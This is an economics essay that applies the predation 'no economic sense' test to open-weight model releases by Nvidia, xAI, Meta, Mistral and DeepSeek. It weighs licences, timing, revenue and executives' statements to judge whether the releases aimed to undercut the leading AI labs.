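Many developers release models to gain users. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, compares small or outdated free models to the free versions of other digital products, which attract customers to the paid versions. A developer with this aim would likely keep its best model closed. One that wants to set an industry standard, so that other companies build tools that fit its products, would likely release a better model and support it with software and documentation.

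We would expect a company that sells a complement to release models that increase demand for it. Foster's example is TensorFlow, Google's free software for building AI models, which worked easily with the specialised chips in Google's cloud business. RedMonk observes that IBM can recover the cost of its free Granite models by selling consulting and software to the companies that use them.

Open releases can also help with recruitment, because many researchers want their work to be public. A company with this motive is likely to publish detailed technical papers with named authors, though it could do that without releasing the weights. Developers who follow scientific norms are likely to share their training data and code too, which most companies keep private. BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, came from a collaborative academic project of this kind.

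Some developers have too few chips to serve all the users their models could attract. They give up little revenue by letting others host a model, since they couldn't have met the demand themselves. If this explains a release, the developer is likely to have waiting lists or strict usage limits, and to become less open once it gets more chips. A developer may also release a model because foreign customers refuse to send their data to a service in its country. In that case, most foreign use is likely to go through local hosts or customers' own machines, and the developer may try to collect fees from the hosts. Both explanations are plausible for Chinese firms.

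Regulation can also favour openness. The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation duties, unless their model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. A developer that wants this exemption would probably choose a licence that meets the law's definition, and would have little reason to open its largest models. A model released for national prestige would probably have public funding and emphasise the national language. The Technology Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory in the United Arab Emirates, released Falcon, which Foster describes as excelling in Arabic.

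A developer may want to hurt a rival and also have several of these other motives. Its reaction to other companies' releases can help to tell them apart. If another firm releases an equally good free model, the developer has little reason left to release its own to deny rents or to get a cheap complement, but it may still do so to attract recruits or gain prestige.

### The "no economic sense" test

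Competition lawyers face a similar problem when a large firm cuts its prices and a smaller rival goes out of business. The firm may have been competing normally, or it may have accepted losses to gain a monopoly. Ordover and Willig, in *An Economic Definition of Predation* (1981), called a practice predatory when it would be profitable only if the rival left the market.

In their example, a firm earns 110 by taking an action that drives out its rival. A milder action would have let the rival survive and earned the firm 105. If the rival had survived the harsher action, the firm would have earned only 100. The firm therefore gave up 5 in pursuit of monopoly profits, so its action was predatory. If the milder action would have earned only 95, the harsher action would have been the better choice even with the rival still in business, so it would have been ordinary competition.

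The economist Gregory Werden (2006) defended a closely related rule, the "no economic sense" test, which treats conduct as exclusionary only if it would make no economic sense without its tendency to eliminate competition. Pate (2005), in *Exclusionary Conduct*, adds that courts should judge whether the conduct made sense from what the firm knew when it acted. So a release that attracted hardly any users may still have made sense if the developer had good reason to expect many.

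The test needs some adapting for AI, because a free model is more likely to reduce a leader's profits than to drive it out of business. With A again standing for adoption and outside help, L for lost licence revenue and m × D for the expected benefit of a weaker leader, a release makes sense only because of the harm to the leader if

A < L < A + m × D.

The release in the earlier example was rent denial. Adoption was worth $180 million and the lost licences were worth $300 million, so the release would have lost $120 million without the $200 million expected from weakening the leader. If adoption had been worth $320 million, the release would have paid for itself even without harming the leader.

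One possible test is whether a company would still release its model if someone refunded the leader every dollar it lost because of the release, while prices stayed as low as the release made them. If so, the company has a sufficient reason other than rent denial. If the company trained the model specifically to give away, the benefits other than rent denial must also cover the cost of training. Ordover and Willig treat investment in new products in the same way.

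They also thought it implausible that a relatively small firm could prey on a rival with a strong market position. This is a reason to doubt claims that laggards practice rent denial, but it is weaker here than in their setting because a laggard can gain without driving the leader out of business.

Failing the adapted test would not make a release illegal. American law against monopolisation applies to a company acting alone only if it has monopoly power or is likely to get it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly*, a report the department withdrew in May 2009.

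### What the test can miss

A company can pass the test even if it very much wanted to hurt its rival, because passing shows only that the release would have been profitable without the harm. The U.S. Department of Justice warned that conduct could pass by earning as little as $1 apart from its effect on competition, however much harm it did. If adoption were worth $301 million in the example, the release would pass by $1 million, even though the developer also expected to gain $200 million from a weaker leader.

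A short-term loss is also poor evidence of a wish to harm anyone. Companies lose money at first on most factories and new products, and a developer may expect a release to pay off over several years. A fair test must count those later benefits. But Kaplow (2024) points out that costly conduct must also be profitable under an innocent explanation. If a developer claims that it gave up $300 million to win programmers' goodwill, that goodwill should plausibly be worth at least that much.

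The result depends on what else the developer could have done with the model. Leaving aside any harm to the leader, the release in the example loses $120 million compared with selling licences but gains $180 million compared with leaving the model unused. The Justice Department distinguished a strict version of the test, which uses the most profitable lawful alternative, from a lenient one that any profit would satisfy. The strict version is better for studying motives, provided the developer knew about the alternative. But even the strict version is little help when few customers would have bought the model, because L is then close to zero and almost any benefit from adoption is enough to pass.

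It can also be hard to separate a company's gain from its rival's loss. In *Exclusionary Conduct, Effect on Consumers, and the Flawed Profit-Sacrifice Standard*, Salop (2006) imagines a firm that earns $10 on each unit it sells and pays suppliers $500 to stop serving a competitor. The firm gains 100 sales at the old price, worth $1,000, and can then raise its price. The payment made sense without any gain from exclusion only if the $1,000 counts as ordinary profit. A programmer who leaves a leader's model for a laggard's free one raises the same difficulty. It seems reasonable to count that programmer under adoption, since the laggard would want the new user whichever company lost one.

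The test assumes that whoever releases the model seeks profit. A government, a university or a billionaire with strong views may accept losing money on a release, so a release that fails the test could still have nothing to do with rivals.

*Debunking Predatory Innovation*, a reply to Ordover and Willig, called their approach to new products "flawed in theory and unworkable in practice". Salop also rejects the test as the sole legal standard but accepts it as one type of evidence of a firm's purpose, which is the only use it needs to serve here.

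### Signs that outsiders can observe

Outsiders rarely know what a developer expected A, L or D to be. They can look for less direct evidence:

| Test | Suggests rent denial | Suggests another motive |
|---|---|---|
| No economic sense | The release would lose money if someone refunded the leader's losses | The release would pay anyway |
| Own sales | The developer gives up substantial sales of the same model | It sells something else, or had few customers to lose |
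| Licence | Almost anyone can host the model, but the leaders can't use it | Large hosts must pay the developer |
| Timing | Releases repeatedly follow the leaders' launches | Releases follow the developer's own schedule |
| Model released | Its best, and close to the leader's in profitable uses | A small or outdated one |
| After catching up | It closes its models (weak evidence) | It keeps releasing its best models |
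| Internal documents | Forecasts count the rival's losses as a benefit | Forecasts rely on users, hiring or sales of other products |

A developer that sells no models of its own can hurt a leading developer at almost no cost, so the lack of a financial sacrifice doesn't prove that it meant no harm. Salop gives the example of a firm that pays an arsonist a modest fee to burn down a competitor's factory. An apparent sacrifice doesn't prove intent to harm either, because the developer may expect the free model to advertise its paid service.

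Licences are ambiguous evidence of a developer's motive because the same terms can serve two purposes. Foster lists Meta's Llama licence as free only for companies with fewer than 700 million users. This limit stops the largest rivals from benefiting, but it also stops a giant company from reselling the model and taking the developer's customers. A licence with no restrictions lets hosts undercut the leader, but it appeals equally to a developer that wants users.

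A release can closely follow a rival's launch by chance, because launches are so frequent. If the leading laboratories make 24 notable launches a year at random times, a release on a random date has a 37% chance of falling within a week after one of them. Three releases in a row would all do so about 5% of the time. A release can also look like a quick response by the date the model was announced but not by the date its weights were published, or the reverse. RedMonk reports that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American ones have often taken a hundred days or more.

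The model's quality is more informative, since a weak model does the leader little harm. But a developer may release its best model for prestige, and a small model may still take over routine work.

An ordinary revenue-seeker might release its models while it is behind and close them once it catches up, so this pattern doesn't show that a company was trying to deny a rival rents. Suppose the adoption gained by releasing a model is always worth $180 million, while selling licences would bring in $100 million when the developer is behind and $300 million once it has caught up. A developer that cares only about its own revenue would release the earlier model and sell the later one. If weakening the leader were worth another $200 million to the developer, it would release both. On these figures, closing the later model is evidence against rent denial. With much larger licence revenue at stake,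 both kinds of developer would close it. Closing a model is better evidence against a firm commitment to scientific openness, although a developer could also do it because of safety concerns or a shortage of money.

Internal documents deserve more weight than any of these signs, particularly budgets and forecasts from before the decision. They can show what the company expected to gain and whether it would have released the model even if doing so didn't hurt a rival. Emails are weaker evidence, since employees of ordinary competitive companies also write about crushing the opposition. Public statements are weaker still because executives tailor them to customers, regulators and possible recruits. For example, according to RedMonk, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted a letter opposing restrictions on open models in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI and Google signed it the next day,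 although both sell closed models.

### Nvidia's Nemotron

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI models, publishes its own open-weight family, Nemotron. Some of the signs could point to rent denial. Nvidia has no better closed model to protect, so it can release its best. RedMonk counts 19 Nvidia models under OpenMDW, a licence for AI models that lets other companies use and host them freely.

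But Nvidia can gain from extra chip sales without harming anyone, and RedMonk notes that Nvidia's margins can pay for developing the models. If a Nemotron model cost $500 million and Nvidia kept 60 cents of each extra dollar of chip sales, about $830 million in extra sales would cover the cost. Nvidia would still earn this money even if someone refunded OpenAI's and Anthropic's losses.

The leaders are also major users of Nvidia's chips, so taking away the money they spend on computing could hurt Nvidia. Nvidia might still want to stop a few laboratories from becoming powerful enough to bargain down chip prices or replace its chips with their own designs. Weakening those laboratories would then be one purpose of the release. Nothing in the public record so far requires that explanation, and extra chip sales are enough to make Nemotron pass the test.

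### xAI's Grok

Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-1 on 17 March 2024. Musk had sued OpenAI 17 days earlier, accusing it of abandoning its founding commitment to develop AI openly for the public's benefit. He was hostile to OpenAI, but that hostility could have led him to release the model even if he did not hope to reduce OpenAI's profits.

Foster classifies Grok-1 as an old version of xAI's model, released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The weights came from a stage of training that ended the previous October, before xAI adapted the model for conversation. xAI sold access to a finished chatbot through the social network X, so it probably gave up little revenue by publishing the raw model. Eleven days after the release, it announced a better version, Grok-1.5, and kept the weights private. OpenAI was already selling the more capable GPT-4, and the licence allowed OpenAI to use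 Grok-1 too.

The timing of the release fits Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI well. He was criticising OpenAI for secrecy while his own company's model was closed, and releasing it removed an easy objection to that criticism. The release also came 13 days after Anthropic launched Claude 3, but that is weak evidence that it was a response to Anthropic.

Good publicity and a more consistent public position could easily have been worth more to xAI than the few sales it risked, so the release probably made sense even if OpenAI lost no revenue. In August 2025, xAI similarly published the weights of Grok 2.5 while selling the newer Grok 4. This time the licence barred developers from using the model to train other models, which protected xAI's work from competitors but did little to threaten the leaders' prices.

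## Did Meta and Mistral open their models to weaken the leaders?

The terms Meta and Mistral set for their open releases, and the models they held back, mostly point to motives other than weakening the leaders. People at both companies have, however, criticised the power of the large American laboratories. Meta earns nearly all of its money from advertising, so it can give a model away without losing much revenue, whereas Mistral sells AI and risks losing a customer with every free copy.

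### Llama and the 700-million-user clause

Meta only partly chose its first open release. In February 2023 it offered the weights of LLaMA to researchers who applied for them, but ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the files online for anyone to download. The leak spread the model widely, but it isn't evidence of what Meta wanted.

Meta deliberately released Llama 2 in July 2023 and let most businesses use it for free. Its stated reason, quoted in Fortune (2023), was that outside developers would find problems in the models and its own teams would learn from how people used them. Entrepreneur notes that the Open Source Initiative refused to call Llama 2 open source because Meta restricted its use.

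One restriction seemed aimed at rivals. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse. The clause covered Google, Microsoft and Apple. But OpenAI and Anthropic, which depended most on selling access to closed models, had far fewer users and could have used Llama 2 without it. Meta also launched the model in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor.

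Meta's desire for revenue explains the clause better. On an earnings call that month, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google would be reselling the model and that Meta should get a portion of the revenue. Meta received a share from companies that hosted Llama, according to a filing in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright suit that authors brought against the company.

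### What Meta stood to gain

Zuckerberg gave his fullest explanation in July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1. In a letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, he complained that Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and said he did not want Meta to depend on a rival's AI in the same way. He also hoped that outsiders would improve Llama and make it an industry standard. Meta had published its data-centre designs years earlier, and he credited the resulting standardisation with saving the company billions of dollars.

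In the letter's best-known argument, Zuckerberg wrote that releasing Llama "doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research" as it does for closed providers (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). He was comparing what Meta loses by opening Llama with what a company like OpenAI would lose by opening its own models, not claiming that Llama takes revenue from OpenAI.

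His claim about Meta's own revenue holds up well. Meta took in $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Advertising made up $63.1 billion of that, according to *Meta-Aktie*, a German analysis of the company's shares. Everything else Meta sells, including smart glasses and access to its models, therefore brought in about $1.5 billion, or 2.3% of the total. The lost licence revenue (L in the earlier notation) must have been closer to zero in the Llama years, because Meta wasn't itself selling access to the models.

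The benefits of adoption (A) did not need to be large to exceed that. Meta expects to invest $135 billion to $145 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres. If outside improvements made that equipment 1% more productive, they would be worth about $1.4 billion. Nobody has shown that Llama's users achieved this, but many people were able to try. Meta counted a billion downloads by March 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*.

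So Llama passes the "no economic sense" test, but passing means little when L is so low, and Meta did have a reason to want the leaders poorer. It competes with OpenAI and Google for people's time, and with Google for advertising. If OpenAI earns less from selling access, it has less to spend on a chatbot that draws people away from Instagram.

Meta also seems to have been preoccupied with OpenAI. *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models* describes executives as obsessed with beating GPT-4 while developing Llama 3. In an October 2023 message made public in the *Kadrey* case, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran Meta's generative AI group, told a colleague that the goal needed to be GPT-4.

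However, a company that wanted a good model for its own products would also try to match the best one. The more useful document from that case is Meta's 2024 forecast that generative AI would bring in $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and as much as $1.4 trillion by 2035. Those figures are Meta's own expected revenue, and Meta does not appear to count OpenAI's losses as a gain in any document made public so far.

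### Closing the best model and opening the second best

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and it disappointed many users. That July, in an essay on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing safety. On an earnings call the same day, he added a commercial reason. Some models were becoming too big for most outsiders to run, and he wondered whether sharing them would mainly help competitors. He didn't name the competitors, but this worry would be odd if he saw open releases as a way to weaken them.

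Meta released its next model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 and kept its weights private. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg promised the Muse family would also include open models. Meta was still behind. According to *Life After Llama*, Muse Spark led on some health and multimodal tests but fell short in programming and agentic work (long tasks that a model carries out with little supervision).

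In July, Meta began charging outside developers for an improved version, Muse Spark 1.1. A Bloomberg report quoted by the technology writer M.G. Siegler put the price at roughly 25% of what OpenAI and Anthropic charged for their top models. Zuckerberg told Bloomberg that some other labs' pricing was "very extreme and has very high margins". Martin Peers, of the news site The Information, thought Meta was prepared to spend a fortune subsidising the model to take market share.

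This is Zuckerberg's clearest public statement about his rivals' margins, and it concerned a closed model. Meta evidently didn't think it had to publish weights to compete on price. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* reports prices for the next version that imply a standard rate of $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens. Moonshot and several other hosts charge $3 and $15 for Kimi K3, which is open. For any task that Muse Spark did as well as Kimi K3, the closed model was holding prices down more than the open one.

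Low prices are also normal for a company entering a crowded market late, which is how Siegler explains Meta's. Meta was partly buying data, since it offered customers an even lower rate of 10 cents for input and 20 cents for output if they let it train on their data. Meta also wasn't the cheapest seller. *Meta Sparks A Price War* notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was about as capable as Muse Spark 1.1 and cost less to run.

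Meta changed course again on 10 August 2026, when it published Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence that is small enough to run on a personal computer (Hugging Face, 2026). It also promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, which *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) calls Meta's most advanced model on the market at the time. *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (eWeek, 2026) says that the weights were due "in the coming weeks" and that Meta had earlier withheld Muse Spark's weights over safety concerns.

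In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg warned against letting a few companies or governments control advanced AI. He wrote that most other laboratories were building AI for large institutions, and that their success would therefore shift power away from individuals. He criticized the leaders' power more than their profits, though the two are hard to separate.

Meta kept its promise nine weeks later. It released Muse Spark Open on 15 October, according to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*. The Arabic news site Arab48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) reports that Meta built it from Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training for use outside Meta's own services. But by the time of the release, Meta had launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it intends to keep proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its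 AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). Zuckerberg calls Muse Wonder "our first frontier model".

The licence for Muse Spark Open also protects Meta's sales. Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* reports that a company with more than $20 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must sign a commercial agreement before it can sell access to the model. Moonshot set the same threshold for Kimi K3. In the newspaper's view, Meta wants to attract developers while stopping cloud companies from profiting freely from its research.

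### What each motive predicts

Meta's reversals say more about its motives than the Llama releases do, because the possible motives predict different choices.

| Motive | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent denial | Open Muse Spark, since Meta is behind | Open the best model and let anyone host it |
| Avoiding dependence on a rival's model | Close it if others supply good free models | Stay closed unless that supply is at risk |
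| Revenue from selling models | Close it once customers will pay | Open an older model, if any, and charge large hosts |
| Goodwill among developers and politicians | Open it | Open a model that Meta can call the best American one |
| Safety | Close it until safeguards are ready | Open it with safeguards, with no need to charge hosts |
| **What Meta did** | **Closed it** | **Opened its second-best model and charged large hosts** |

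Meta's behavior in both April and October fits poorly with the idea that it opened its models to deny rivals monopoly profits. In April, Meta was behind and its rivals were earning more from models than ever, so if it wanted to hurt them, it should have been most willing to publish its models then. In October, it held back its best model and limited competition between hosts.

The rent-denial explanation can still hold despite the first of these failures. Chinese developers were already giving away strong models by April 2026, so Meta could have left the work and expense to them. But by that reasoning the October release makes little sense, because the free Chinese models had improved since April. On a programming test that Arab48 cites from Meta's results, Muse Spark Open scored 76.4 and Kimi K3 scored 85. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests programming agents, Muse Spark Open scored 6% and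 the Chinese model GLM-5.3 scored 40%, according to a chart in Mistral's announcement of its own competing model. Muse Spark Open therefore did little to lower what the leaders could charge for programming.

Muse Spark Open may have more effect on customers who refuse to use Chinese models. Meta calls it the most capable American open-weight model, and it might well limit what the leaders can charge these customers. This is probably the best remaining argument that the October release was meant to deny rivals monopoly profits. But these customers would mostly buy access from large cloud companies, which are the hosts Meta wants to charge.

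The closing, the timing of the reopening and the licence are all consistent with Meta wanting revenue. Meta also needed the money more than before. *Meta-Aktie* reports that Meta's investment exceeded its operating cash flow in the third quarter. Zuckerberg said on that quarter's earnings call that Muse, the company's new AI agent, could become highly profitable within a few years, according to Eastmoney's *Muse点燃AI增长新叙事！Meta财报会* (2026).

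Revenue alone doesn't explain why Meta returned to releasing open models, but a political motive helps explain it. Zuckerberg was asking Washington to make it easier for American developers to use data and to train models on other models' outputs. Nolan suggests that the open releases gave Meta a political argument for support and set it apart from its closed rivals. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* adds an explanation it admits is cynical, that Zuckerberg just wanted to be in the conversation.

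Another explanation is that Meta paused its open releases while it reorganised. PYMNTS's *Zuckerberg’s Essay Says the Future of AI Is Personal Superintelligence* reports that Zuckerberg said they would resume now that the new Superintelligence Labs was running. That fits the gap between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, but even a busy new lab could have uploaded Muse Spark in April. Safety probably played some part too, given the extra training, but it doesn't explain why large hosts have to pay.

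### Mistral's changing terms

Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded Mistral in April 2023, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*. Lample and Lacroix had helped build the first LLaMA at Meta. In a memo for investors, the founders argued that American companies were forming an oligopoly and that Europe had no serious contender. They planned to publish some models and sell others, sometimes giving paying customers the weights.

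The memo's complaint about an oligopoly could be read as a plan to undercut the leaders' profits, but Mistral's founders also wanted to build models because they expected most of the new industry's value to lie in them. If free models wiped out the profits from selling models, Mistral would lose its business too, while Meta would still have Facebook and Instagram.

Mistral has changed the terms for its largest models several times:

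| Date | Model | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| September and December 2023 | Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B | Free for any use (Apache 2.0) |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | Closed |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Free for research, paid licence for commercial use |
| December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Free for any use (Apache 2.0) |
| October 2026 | Mistral Large 4 | Free to use and adapt, paid licence to sell access |

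Mistral kept its best model closed in 2024 while it was behind OpenAI, as Meta did two years later. Mistral presented the model, Mistral Large, as second only to GPT-4 among those that customers could rent. It also agreed to sell the model through Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft invested €15 million in the company. If Mistral had mainly wanted to reduce OpenAI's profits, it would hardly have kept its strongest model closed and sold it through OpenAI's main backer.

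Mistral seems to have set its terms according to what it could hope to sell. By late 2025, companies could get excellent Chinese models for free, and few would have paid much for a closed model that was no better. Mistral gave up little by publishing Large 3 and gained wide distribution. Microsoft hosted that model too and promoted it as the strongest fully open model developed outside China. This fits Habibi's finding that companies are more likely to open a model when it has only a small lead over the best free one.

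Large 4 was more competitive, and Mistral tightened the terms. Mistral opened a preview on 6 October 2026 and planned to release the weights on 27 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). It released them two days late, after three weeks of further training that raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 28% to 41% (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Anyone can use the model commercially, but a company needs a paid licence from Mistral to offer it to others as a service (news.at, *Mistral Large 4*).

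### How a seller of models can afford to give them away

The Large 4 licence preserves much of the revenue that Mistral could otherwise lose, because hosts have to pay. Even the compressed version of the model needs four of Nvidia's recent data-centre chips, so many customers will prefer to rent access or pay for help. Mistral sells both, along with computing capacity. Investors cover part of its training costs, and they put in €3 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of more than €21 billion.

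European customers also give Mistral a reason to share its weights. A ministry or bank that worries about American control wants a model that nobody can switch off, reprice or inspect from abroad. Keeping the weights on its own machines protects it even if Mistral fails or is bought by an American company. Mistral relies heavily on this appeal. Le Recul's *Mistral Large 4* (2026) notes that the company announced the model under the slogan "Forged in Europe. Designed for AI sovereignty" (translated). The model's early testers included governments.

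But demand for independence doesn't fully explain why Mistral gives the weights to everyone. Suppose 60 customers would rent a closed model, each bringing Mistral €1 million in profit, and another 30 will buy only if they hold the weights. A closed model earns €60 million. If Mistral publishes the weights, it earns the same €1 million from each of the 30 by helping them run the model, but 15 of the first group leave and run the model without paying Mistral. Mistral then earns €75 million, which is more than it would from a closed model. But it would earn €90 million by selling the weights privately to the 30 and renting the model to the other 60.

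On these made-up figures, publishing must bring in another €15 million to be worthwhile. Some of that could come from programmers who try the model for free and later recommend it at work. Publicity could also help Mistral raise money and hire researchers. Feedback is a less convincing benefit, because Mistral was already getting it from customers during the closed preview. The European Union's exemption for open models is unlikely to explain the release, because Large 4 may be too big to qualify.

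If one euro in every hundred that the leaders lost eventually reached Mistral as extra profit, the release would have to cost them €1.5 billion to make up the missing €15 million. That seems far too much to expect from Large 4. GLM-5.3 was already free and scored 40% on Terminal-Bench, only one point less than Large 4. Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens per task on a wider set of programming tests, so it could make programming help from free models much cheaper. But the hosting licence keeps other companies from pushing the price down to the cost of the chips. The leaders also still have a better product to sell. In blind comparisons that Mistral itself published, graders preferred code from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over Large 4's code 78% of the time.

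### Which facts decide

The case for rent denial is strongest for Llama 3.1, which came closest to what a company would publish if it wanted to hurt the leaders:

| Sign | Llama 3.1 (2024) | Muse Spark Open (2026) | Mistral Large 4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own sales at risk | Almost none | Some, but the licence protects them | Many, but the licence protects them |
| Hosting | Open to most companies | Large companies need an agreement | Every host needs a paid licence |
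| Model released | Meta's best | Meta's second best | Mistral's best |
| Timing | July 2024, two months after GPT-4o | After Meta's own stronger model | Announced three weeks ahead |

By Raschka's count, Llama 3.1 was only 71 days behind the closed models at its release, and Meta was large enough that it was certain to compete with OpenAI and Google again. Zuckerberg may well have liked the thought of OpenAI losing money, but Meta would probably have released Llama 3.1 even if the leaders had lost none. It could expect cheaper computing, easier recruitment and less dependence on its rivals, and it was giving up almost nothing in return.

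The hosting terms are the best evidence about the later models. A company trying to deny rivals monopoly profits would want as many hosts as possible, but Meta and Mistral both chose to charge hosts once they had models they could hope to sell. Both had also closed their best models while they were still behind, which is hard to explain if their main aim was to weaken the leaders.

Budgets or forecasts from before the releases could still overturn this conclusion for Meta. If its planners counted OpenAI's lost revenue as a benefit and could not justify releasing Llama without it, the release would count as rent denial, despite Zuckerberg's public explanations. Such a document would be more surprising from Mistral, because a small company that earns its money by selling models has little to gain from driving down their price.

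## Why did DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba release their weights?

Like Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot sell access to their own models, so they could lose customers by publishing the weights. Alibaba sells models too, but it also runs a large cloud business that earns money when people rent its computers to run a model. DeepSeek lets anyone host its best models for free, Moonshot charges large hosts, and Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship private in November 2026.

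### DeepSeek's price cut

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek and funded its early models through his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He explained his thinking in a July 2024 interview with a publication of the Chinese technology site 36Kr, published in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*. In May 2024, the company had released V2, an open-weight model that cost 1 yuan (about 14 US cents) per million tokens, one-seventieth the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Five days later, another Chinese developer, Zhipu, cut the price of an entry-level model. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, then cut its flagship model's price to match DeepSeek's, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed.

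Liang said the price war surprised him. A new design had made V2 much cheaper to run, and DeepSeek had added a small margin to its costs. He hadn't expected bigger companies with higher costs to match the price at a loss. Fortune (2025) also describes the price war as one between DeepSeek and larger Chinese companies, so the price war is poor evidence of a plan to reduce American companies' profits.

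Liang's reasons for charging little may not be his reasons for publishing weights. The price war began with the price DeepSeek charged for V2 on its own service, and ByteDance matched it with a closed model, so the war didn't depend on V2 being free to download. Open weights also don't guarantee a low price. Kimi K3 is free to download but costs about as much per task as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

DeepSeek most famously combined low prices with open weights in January 2025, when it released R1. It charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for its comparable model, o1. It also published R1's weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone, including OpenAI, use, change or resell the model. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, from August 2026, DeepSeek has released all its models since then under the same licence, including V4, its main release of 2026.

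Despite its low prices, DeepSeek does not seem to have been selling at a loss to hurt rivals. In February 2025 the company calculated that it could take in $562,027 a day, about six and a half times what it spent on running its models. It assumed that every user paid R1's full price, although its app was free, and it left out the cost of training.

### Liang's reasons for publishing weights

In the 2024 interview, Liang said that secrecy protects a developer only for a while, since even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He said DeepSeek lost nothing by sharing, and that it earned the company respect and pleased its researchers, who liked to see others build on their work. He called openness "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that DeepSeek would not close its models. DeepSeek also published papers, which might have pleased the researchers almost as much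 as releasing the weights.

A longer account comes from a leaked transcript of a four-hour meeting that Liang held with investors in May 2026. DeepSeek has not confirmed that the transcript is authentic (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). The Chinese business site Huxiu published a long version (2026, *梁文锋投资者交流会*) and warned that software had transcribed the recording without separating the speakers, so names and numbers may be wrong. The transcript agrees with the 2024 interview on several points. ChinaTalk also reports that Liang was angry enough about the leak to pause a funding round, which makes a forgery less likely.

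In the transcript, Liang argues that AI might eventually make up 10% of the economy, and that any company trying to keep all of that for itself would meet too much resistance to survive. He therefore thinks a developer needs some way to limit its own gains, and that openness is part of it. This is almost the reverse of rent denial, because he is talking about limiting DeepSeek's own profits.

His other main reason is his staff. He told the investors that giving models away makes employees proud and holds the team together, and that a stable team is the one thing he can't compromise on. When DeepSeek cut the price of one model to a quarter of what it had been, people cheered in the company chat.

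Liang also denied that open weights cost DeepSeek any revenue, as long as it wants only a limited profit. In *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？*, a collection of 52 of his remarks published by the technology publication Elsewhere (2026), he says openness would hurt a company that wanted a hundred times as much. This fits the price ceiling that open models create. A company that already charges less than other companies hosting its models could afford to charge loses nothing when they are free to compete.

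Liang was not worried about those hosts. He thought small companies lacked the means to run DeepSeek's models well and large ones would struggle to organise the work. He also guessed that Alibaba's and Tencent's costs were several times his own. According to Huxiu's summary of the meeting, DeepSeek's price already left other hosts no profit. That is probably an exaggeration, since Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 in 2025. But if Liang believed other hosts could make no profit, he also believed he was giving up very little by publishing the weights.

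### What DeepSeek sacrifices

Liang said that DeepSeek sets its prices so that new equipment pays for itself in about ten months. He considered this a reasonable profit, given the risks and the money already spent on research. For example, servers that cost $1 million and earn back $100,000 a month would bring in $3.6 million if they lasted three years. *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (Wu, 2026) notes that it is unclear whether Liang was counting revenue or profit after running costs. One person at the meeting objected that a ten-month payback was too profitable, and Liang agreed that he had room to cut prices further.

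He also claimed that if DeepSeek doubled its prices, customers would use about as many tokens and its revenue would nearly double. At one point he imagined the company earning several hundred million dollars from businesses in 2026. If it earned $300 million and he was right about demand, its low prices would cost it almost $300 million a year in lost revenue.

That would be a large sacrifice, and by Kaplow's reasoning an innocent explanation has to make it worthwhile. Liang says that restraint improves DeepSeek's chances of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, and that AGI will be worth far more than today's sales. If he really expects such a large reward, and keeping good researchers raises those chances even slightly, the sacrifice makes sense even if it does no harm to OpenAI.

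The sacrifice also comes from the low price, not the open weights, since DeepSeek could have charged as little for a closed model. And if demand hardly responds to price, as Liang believes, he can't have expected low prices to win many customers from American companies.

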